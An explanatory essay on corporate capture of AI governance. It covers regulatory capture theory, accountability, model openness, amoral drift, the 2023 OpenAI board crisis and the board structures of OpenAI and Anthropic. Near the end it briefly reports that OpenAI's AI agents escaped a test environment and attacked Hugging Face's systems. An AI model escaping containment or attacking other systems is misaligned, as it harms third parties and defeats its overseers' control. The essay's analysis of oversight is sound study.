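# Corporate capture of AI governance, and whether open and forkable models improve accountability

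## What capture, accountability and openness mean

Corporate capture of AI governance happens when companies that build artificial intelligence steer the bodies meant to oversee them towards commercial ends. Those bodies include the companies' own boards of directors, legislatures and regulatory agencies. Several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, profess a public mission but depend on investors for money and on a few large suppliers for computing power, so capture could affect their boards as well as their regulators. One proposed remedy is for developers to publish their models, so that outsiders could examine them, rebuild them, or take them and run their own versions. Whether this would make developers more accountable depends a good deal on what "capture", "accountable" and "open" mean, all of which people use loosely.

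### Capture of a regulator

The best-known version of the idea is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce. It can tax, forbid and license, and firms that steer this power can profit from it. They may seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash is often a worse choice than a rule that keeps rivals out, because it attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to split it with every new refiner.

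Voters could refuse such bargains, but each loses little from any one rule and so has little reason to study it. The firms have a lot at stake and can pay for skilled representatives.

Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s and found stricter limits where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with long hauls may have had sparse populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A regulator with only the public in mind might have set the same limits. This does not easily explain the rules in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed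 with the railway. Still, the objection applies to AI too, because a rule that suits a large company may still be a good rule, and suiting the company does not prove capture.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and later writers have defined it in several ways. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research that followed Stigler, gives a wide and a narrow definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes. In the wide sense, capture covers every way in which special interests influence what the state does. In the narrow sense, it happens when regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should be controlling them. Neither sense fits AI well, because the wide one includes almost all lobbying, even the useful kind, and the narrow one leaves out legislatures and any industry in which several firms compete.

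Wei, Ezell and colleagues offer a more workable test in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Under their test, capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This excludes cases where a company's expertise helps an agency write a sound rule, or where legislators write a bad rule without industry influence. The harmful outcome can be a weak rule or no rule at all, as well as the barrier to new entrants that Stigler had in mind.

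The first condition is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the public interest is. In 17 interviews with AI policy experts, Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for regulation. Most of the experts did not think, in early 2024, that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which capture has happened once public bodies and their rules serve companies ahead of the public. It counts the spread of the story that "regulation stifles innovation" as a pattern of capture. Under the two-condition test, spreading that story is only influence until it leads to a harmful policy. The stricter test seems better for judging whether a given body is captured, and the looser one for noticing early that it might be. Under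 either test, capture comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, summing up a volume of case studies, call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional".

### Capture of a company's own board

Capture, in a sense broad enough to cover both company boards and regulators, is the process by which an interested party gets the body meant to oversee it to serve its own interests. A board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, but the managers it oversees may capture it. Bebchuk and Fried, in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, argue that the board of a listed company with many scattered shareholders can't be expected to bargain at arm's length with the managers, who therefore have substantial influence over their own pay. One reason is that chief executives usually have a say in who joins the board.

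At a company with a public mission, the pressure can also come from people who do not manage it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pressure from Microsoft, a large investor that also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and from employees OpenAI could not replace got him reinstated within days. According to *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, the episode suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. The episode is good evidence that the board could not enforce its decision, but weaker evidence of capture, because a board may also reverse a decision it comes to see as a mistake, and because it is disputed who holds final control at the leading AI companies.

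Fixing the capture of a regulator does not fix the capture of a company's board, or vice versa. A strict regulator can supervise a company whose directors have stopped resisting its investors, and a regulator that demands nothing can supervise one with a conscientious board. Outsiders can also see much less of a board's work than a regulator's, because directors meet in private, while regulators in most democracies have to publish their rules and often the comments they received on the drafts.

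### Accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, so he defined it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the official or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is whoever may call for the account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but his definition is not limited to public bodies.

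Bovens included consequences deliberately. He argued that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information, in reply to scholars who held that reporting and debate were enough. The sanction does not have to be used. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste but not stop it, and they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

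The definition excludes some things that are often mistaken for accountability, such as transparency and consultation. A company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. Consultation means asking the public for its views before a decision, which is different from answering for the decision afterwards.

The obligation to explain is harder to define. Bovens allows it to be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel bound to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. Much of AI safety may not meet that condition, because it relies on obligations that companies wrote for themselves and can usually rewrite. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. It notes that most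 such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of them into law.

Three questions apply to any proposed check on an AI company. Does it give outsiders information about what the company has done? Does it give them the standing to demand an explanation, and oblige the company to reply? Does it give them, or somebody they can turn to, the power to impose consequences? A separate question about whether outsiders can judge the company's conduct is unnecessary, because anyone with the facts can do so.

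Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for children. A parents' group opens an account, writes to the chatbot as a twelve-year-old would, and receives advice on buying alcohol. The group now has information, but when it asks the company how it tested the product, it gets a form letter back because it has no standing to insist. A consumer regulator with a legal right to the test records has standing, and if it can also fine the company or suspend the service, it has power. The parents can give the regulator their transcripts, and a newspaper that prints them may do the company some harm before any official acts. Without the transcripts and test records, however, the regulator cannot tell a false claim from a true one, so its power to fine is of little use.

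### What a developer can release

The information in that example came from talking to the chatbot. How much more outsiders could learn depends on which parts of the model the developer gives them.

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text or images, called the training data, and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the model's errors. The software that does this is the training code. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, which adapts a finished model to a new task or changes how it behaves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, so people who could never afford to build a large model can still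 alter one.

A programmer can read ordinary source code and work out what the program will do, but investigators learn what a model's weights do mostly by running the model and measuring what happens. The training data and the developer's records therefore matter more than they do for ordinary software. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, accordingly treats openness as a separate question for each component, including the data, weights, code and documentation. It also cites a simpler scale from 2023, in which the researcher Irene Solaiman distinguished six levels of access. The table follows her levels.

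| Step of release | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read what the developer chooses to say about the model |
| Staged release | Try the model, if the developer picks you as a tester |
| Hosted access through a website or app | Put questions to the model and record the answers |
| Programming access, usually paid | Run thousands of tests automatically and build products, for as long as the developer permits |
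| Downloadable weights | Run, study and fine-tune a copy on your own machines, within the licence |
| Fully open release | Search the training data, rerun the training code and retrace how the developer made the model |

A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a service run by its developer or by a host the developer has licensed. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify, subject to the licence. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. Companies and journalists often blur this difference by calling all downloadable models "open source". CSET would reserve that term for models that meet the ten established criteria for open-source software. It excludes Meta's Llama 2 because the model's licence departs from those criteria, even though anyone could download the weights.

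The largest jump in the table comes with downloadable weights. The developer of a hosted model can alter it overnight, so a test from last month may describe a version that no longer exists. The developer cannot alter a downloaded copy or take it back, whatever others do with it. As Nobel and colleagues object, a single scale hides some things. If a developer publishes the weights but keeps the data secret, outsiders can establish that a chatbot gives children bad advice but cannot find out what in its training caused this.

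### Inspecting, replicating and forking

Inspection means examining what a developer has released, to learn how a model behaves or why. Replication means rebuilding a model, or repeating a result, independently of the people who first produced it. In an open replication, the second team also publishes its materials. Replication requires the developer to release much more than inspection does. According to CSET, access to the training data may help explain a model's outputs, but replicating the model typically requires nearly all of its components and knowledge of how it was developed.

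A fork is an independent version of a project, built from the project's published materials and governed by different people. The term comes from software, where programmers unhappy with a project's direction can copy its code and develop it separately. A shop that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions has modified the model but not forked it, because it has not set up a rival project with separate control over future development.

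If the company in the earlier example released its chatbot in full, inspectors could pose as a child in ten thousand conversations with it and count the harmful replies. Researchers could train the model with and without the filter that the company says makes it safe, and see whether the filter makes a difference. Both tests would produce better information than the parents had, but neither would oblige the company to explain itself. A group of schools might instead fork the chatbot, retrain it to a stricter standard and put it under their own board. The company would still owe them no explanation, but it might lose customers to them, which would be a consequence of a kind. How much that would hurt the company depends on whether the schools can afford to keep their version up to date.

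## How commercial pressure acts on a company with a public mission

The parents who tested the chatbot could not see the company's records or punish it. A company's own board can do both, so a board that takes a public mission seriously ought to be a strong check. Boards can still give way to commercial pressure. Scholars disagree about whether that pressure comes from small shareholders, each too unimportant to feel responsible for the result, or from staff and suppliers the company cannot do without.

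### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift". They model a listed company with many small shareholders that can do business in a "clean" way or in a "dirty" way that earns more but harms other people. The shareholders care about money, but they care about the harm only as far as they feel responsible for it, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that somebody else made dirty.

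Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it keeps its mission and $108 if it drops the mission. Dropping it would do $30 of harm to other people for every share. A bidder who cares only about money offers all the shareholders $105 a share and promises to buy whatever they sell, even if the bid for control fails. The bidder also announces that, once in control, it will make any holdouts sell their shares for $102.

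A small shareholder who gives the harm half the weight of their own money counts it as $15. If the decision were theirs alone, they would refuse, because $15 outweighs $5. But there are thousands of shareholders, and the chance that this person's sale decides the outcome may be 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of deciding the outcome | Gain from selling | Harm as the shareholder counts it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
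| 1 in 1,000 | $5 | ½ × $30 × 0.001 = $0.015 | Sell |
| 1 (certain) | $5 | ½ × $30 × 1 = $15 | Refuse |

On these figures, a shareholder sells unless they have more than a one in three chance of being decisive. Holding out also earns less whether the bid fails or succeeds. If it fails, a shareholder who sold can buy back at $100 and keep the difference, and if it succeeds, one who refused gets $102 instead of $105. Every shareholder reasons this way, so the bid succeeds even if most of them would have liked to keep the mission. A board that expects this has a reason to drop the mission first, because then the bidder has nothing to gain.

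A vote on the same offer would turn out differently. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote as if their vote were decisive, because it matters only when it is, so the second row of the table applies. Anyone who gave the harm more than a sixth of the weight they gave their own money would vote against the bidder.

A rich idealist can't easily restore the mission either, because they would have to pay $108 for shares that would be worth $100 once they had done so. Every other idealist would also rather somebody else took that loss. Takeovers therefore push companies towards profit and rarely away from it.

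This may only partly describe real companies. Hart and Zingales themselves call the unrestricted takeover market a thing of the past in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have "poison pills", defences that in effect make a bidder win a vote first. The remaining drift comes mostly from directors and fund managers who believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

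The psychology is also open to question. As ProMarket explains, the drift follows if shareholders judge an act only by its consequences. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule of acting only as they would want everyone to act could refuse to sell, however small their influence. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, describes a dramatic rise in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of steps that may lower a company's market value. This fits the voting half of their model and counts against the common idea that shareholders want only profit.

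Founders can try to protect a company's mission in several ways, including shares with extra votes, a mission statement in the charter, and a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. OpenAI tried something close to the last of these. Hart and Zingales thought that such a board worked well in charitable foundations but had a drawback in a business, because it also protects incompetent managers, and that founders who tried it rarely succeeded.

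### Superstakeholders

In 2023 OpenAI was a private company, so it did not have many small shareholders for a bidder to exploit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law, therefore amends the theory. It argues that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both limited ordinary investors' control of the board, but they also gave large stakes in future profits to their employees and to the technology companies that supplied them. The chapter calls these employees and companies "superstakeholders". They gain when profits rise, as shareholders do, but unlike most shareholders they can also cripple the company by leaving.

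A start-up has little choice but to pay staff with a share of the profits it hopes to make later, because it cannot afford what scarce engineers could demand in cash and banks are reluctant to lend to it. An employee on a plain salary has reason to prefer a stable company, since they may lose their job if a gamble fails and will earn nothing extra if it succeeds. Shares change this by giving the employee a large part of the gains from a successful gamble. Layoffs are also less of a threat to AI developers, who can find another job quickly.

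Current and former OpenAI employees have had large sums at stake. A February 2024 deal that let employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Some individual stakes became public in the spring of 2026, when the courts heard a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, confirmed a stake worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, put his at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

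Microsoft was a different kind of superstakeholder, both investor and supplier. Much of its investment was probably credits for its own cloud computers. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the investment had been a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, GeekWire reported.

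In Hart and Zingales's model, companies drift because each shareholder has too little influence. Superstakeholders, who each have a great deal of influence, are a harder problem for a board because it can take away investors' votes but cannot stop engineers from resigning.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 moved its business into a for-profit company that the nonprofit's directors controlled. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists six directors in its chronology: Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The directors chose their own successors. They apparently had no duty except to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone, and OpenAI warned investors in writing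 to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company but had no vote on who ran it.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman by video call and announced that it had lost confidence in him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision minutes earlier, publicly supported the partnership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company collapse, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission.

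Two days later the board, still holding out, appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal. Courthouse News reported that Nadella later testified he had feared a mass departure and wanted to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. Microsoft also offered a job to every OpenAI employee, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

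On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted with the board three days before. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman, also signed. The directors gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. GeekWire reported that Microsoft executives and Altman had exchanged messages about candidates for the new board in the days after his dismissal.

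Sutskever and Murati later left to found companies. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had decided to disband two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of the teams before leaving, testified that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products, and that the new directors did not have the same safety experience as the old ones, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

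The board's reason for dismissing Altman is still disputed. Fried and Reiter, who rely on press reports, think it acted at least partly out of concern that he was rushing products to market and creating safety risks. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

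A committee of OpenAI's new board, an interested party, commissioned the review, and OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Testimony at the 2026 trial nevertheless supports what the review found about trust. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the directors, according to RTÉ. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reported. The testimony is useful evidence about 2023, although the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

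Trust and safety are hard to separate here because the directors depended on Altman to know what OpenAI was about to release. By one press account, they learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it had happened. McCauley testified that they doubted they could believe what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them could lose their ability to oversee safety, even if they object to no particular product. Still, if WilmerHale was right, the crisis is a poor example of investors defeating a board that had tried to stop a dangerous model.

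Microsoft's offer put each employee in a position similar to that of the small shareholder in Hart and Zingales's model, although the model does not apply directly because nobody bid for the shares. Anyone who stayed while hundreds left would have had a job in an emptied company and shares worth very little. Outside investors were already considering valuing them at zero. One employee's refusal to sign would hardly have changed the outcome, so even an employee who sided with the board had some reason to sign.

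The superstakeholder theory is better at explaining why the threat worked than why employees made it. Together, the staff and Microsoft could take away the company's workforce and computing power, leaving the directors in full legal control of almost nothing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that its account of the employees' motives is speculative. They may have signed to protect their shares, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry with a board that would not explain itself. Nadella also complained that the directors gave him no clear answers. Employees without shares might have signed the same letter, particularly if Microsoft had offered them jobs.

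The same chapter suggests giving staff more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when accidents happen. However, a board that has itself drifted from the mission could choose easy measures of safety, and such awards typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The chapter also suggests paying staff and suppliers with money borrowed on terms that penalise the company for abandoning its mission, such as cheap loans that turn into shares if it does. But few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of a mission, at least on the scale that AI companies need.

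### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter draw a different lesson from the same crisis. They argue that mission guardians, the people with the power to put a company's mission before its investors' returns, may do too much as well as too little. The usual complaint, which the superstakeholder theory shares, is that guardians do too little because investors and staff wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that this happens. But investors cannot replace guardians, and no one can devise a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore harm both the investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

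The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The arrangement had some effect. By the board's account, its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

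In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law barred the local licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories, so Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, and the new parent company introduced term limits that removed the board's chair.

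Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, most of the directors lost their seats, and the researchers with the strongest reputation for caring about safety eventually left. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". They believe directors appointed by investors would have avoided both disasters.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. A guardian who answers to nobody is not accountable in Bovens's sense, however good their intentions. Both boards also seem to have misjudged how much power they had. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they acted hastily and without warning the people whose support they would need.

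The evidence for "double trouble" is limited. Fried and Reiter count only two companies that have ever had guardians whom investors could not remove, and one of those arrangements lasted two decades before it failed. The damage at Ben & Jerry's is hard to measure because Unilever, which lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, published disappointing results in the same days. The directors also won concessions in a later settlement, which committed Unilever to buying Palestinian almonds and paying $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, though the two sides soon fell out over carrying it out. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had left Altman in place. Fried and Reiter write mainly about the risk to investors, and they say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians of this kind. Fried discloses having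 been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Both cases can also be read as showing that the guardians had too little practical power for the legal power they held. On this reading, their decisions backfired because others controlled what those decisions depended on, namely the right to sell the ice cream in one case and the engineers and computers in the other. Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's rules do. This would make a sudden collapse less likely, but it would also give guardians another reason to avoid a fight they ought to have. It seems more useful to ask, before giving anyone the power to stop a company, whether its staff and suppliers could carry on elsewhere.

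### Competition and safety policies

Microsoft's job offer worked because OpenAI's staff could do the same work for somebody else. Competition also affects a company when no staff are threatening to leave. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will rush to take up the profitable projects those guardians turn down.

Hart and Zingales describe a case in which competition reduces the profit a company gives up by behaving well. As an invented example, suppose a product costs $60 to make carelessly and $80 to make carefully. At a price of $100, a careful company gives up $20 of profit on each one. If competition drives the price down to $70, a careful company has to close, but it gives up only the $10 per product that the careless method would have earned. Shareholders who dislike the harm may find it easier to accept closure when they give up so little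 profit. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and staff who want the company to survive will probably disagree.

The case closer to AI is two companies that sell much the same product, one of which has already chosen the dirty method. If the other stays clean and has higher costs, it loses its customers to its rival, which does the harm anyway, and possibly more of it. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do if you didn't, but they leave the question open.

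AI developers face that question when they write their safety policies, which set out the dangers they will test for and when they will hold a model back. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had weakened its commitments. According to the passage Fried and Reiter quote, the company had previously paused development of a model if it could be classified as dangerous, but said it would end this practice if a competitor released a comparable or superior one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition. Anthropic was the company best known for its caution, so the pressure on others is probably at least as strong.

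There is a reasonable case for a condition like this. If the public can already use an equally dangerous model, one developer's pause may prevent little harm, while that developer loses revenue, staff and perhaps influence over the rest of the industry. Fried and Reiter make a similar point about guardians, who can do less for the public by slowing one company once its rivals have caught up. A promise with an exception may also be more honest than an absolute promise that the company's investors and employees would never let it keep.

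But a second dangerous model can add to the harm done by the first. It may be cheaper, reach different users or lack one of the first model's safeguards. Somebody also has to decide whether the rival's model is comparable, and if the developer decides, it has a strong commercial reason to say yes.

The condition becomes more troubling when several companies adopt it. Suppose two of three developers promise to hold back dangerous models unless a competitor releases one, and the third promises nothing. Once the third releases a dangerous model, the other two can follow without breaking their promises, so the least careful company sets the standard for all three. Outsiders who read the two policies could foresee this, but the policies alone would give them no right to object and no way to penalise anyone. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who think AI is a serious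 threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements. In this example, a law binding the third company would make it much easier for the other two to keep an unconditional promise.

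## Who can overrule whom at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until such a law exists, a safety policy depends on the people inside the company who can insist on it. At OpenAI, those people sit on the board of a charitable foundation. Anthropic lets an independent trust choose most of its directors but gives its founders most of the votes on other matters. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose directors oversee it much as they would any other business.

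Suppose one of these companies has trained a model that should earn $2 billion in its first three months. Tests suggest it could help criminals break into hospital networks. The chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough and plans to release the model on Monday, but one director wants to stop the release.

### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It could sell that whole stake and still control the company through a special class of stock, Class N. According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar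 and Bracy, 2026), Class N stock gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions".

Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object to its restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured commitments from OpenAI to use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California.

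Under OpenAI's written agreement with California, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation must give the committee proper staff and resources, and it had a year to add a director who did not also sit on the commercial board. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

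In the example, an internal Safety Advisory Group would first assess the model and recommend safeguards, and then the chief executive or his stand-in would decide whether to release it. The director who objects could try to persuade a majority of the commercial board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. If that failed, the director could turn to the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no obligations to the company's investors. If the committee ordered a halt, Monday's release would not go ahead, even if the commercial board wanted it to.

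A committee's power to delay a product is easier to use than the power OpenAI's directors tried to use in November 2023, when they dismissed a chief executive whom the staff wanted back. Delaying one product gives employees much less reason to threaten to resign.

If the committee sided with the chief executive, the director's last resort would be the full Foundation board, which can replace the commercial one. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so a director who had just lost a vote on the commercial board would be asking most of those who won it to reverse their own decision. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom sit on both boards. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a nonprofit-only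 director. Two executives from banking and finance had joined both boards in July.

The overlap has one advantage, which is that it keeps the Foundation's directors informed about the company. OpenAI's earlier board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch only afterward, and a Foundation board made up only of outsiders might be as badly informed. OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by letting Christiano attend the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. It could do the same for more directors, which would keep them informed without making them responsible for the company's profits.

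Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's own 26% stake might also make a director hesitate over a delay, even one who owned no shares and cared only about the mission. Aguilar and Bracy mention a possible valuation of $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth $260 billion. If a delay then cut the share price by 5%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on charity.

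Some directors also have money in companies that deal with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders. Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A supplier's shareholders usually want its customer to grow, though these stakes are not evidence that anyone voted improperly.

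It is also unclear how much the committee does in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the review's account, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, just before the incident. Another coalition of critics had already questioned how much a handful of part-time directors could supervise. The committee might have prevented the attack through its power to change safety procedures, but not through its power to halt releases, because the attack did not involve one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had asked for any changes to the procedures.

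Aguilar and Bracy also point out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". A model that helps criminals attack hospitals would surely count, but a chatbot that flatters lonely teenagers to keep them talking might not. If the company treats such a problem as a product quality issue, the committee may never hear of it, and the rule that directors must set profits aside would not apply.

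### Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer, and it designed its structure before any crisis forced it to. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as "financially disinterested". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust's special shares let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. It can now elect and remove four of the seven.

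Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It divided its stock into five classes for the listing, so the people who share in the profits are often not the people who vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
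| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven together. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the founders' share, its votes split in proportion to the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

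In the example, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what its models can do, would look for abilities that might help attackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then judge whether the risk assessment and the release plan were adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes one exception. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

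That exception partly addresses the worry that a developer has a commercial reason to call a rival's model comparable, because the trustees, who have no financial interest in the answer, have to agree. But the chief executive in the example is relying on the model's safeguards, so he would not need their approval.

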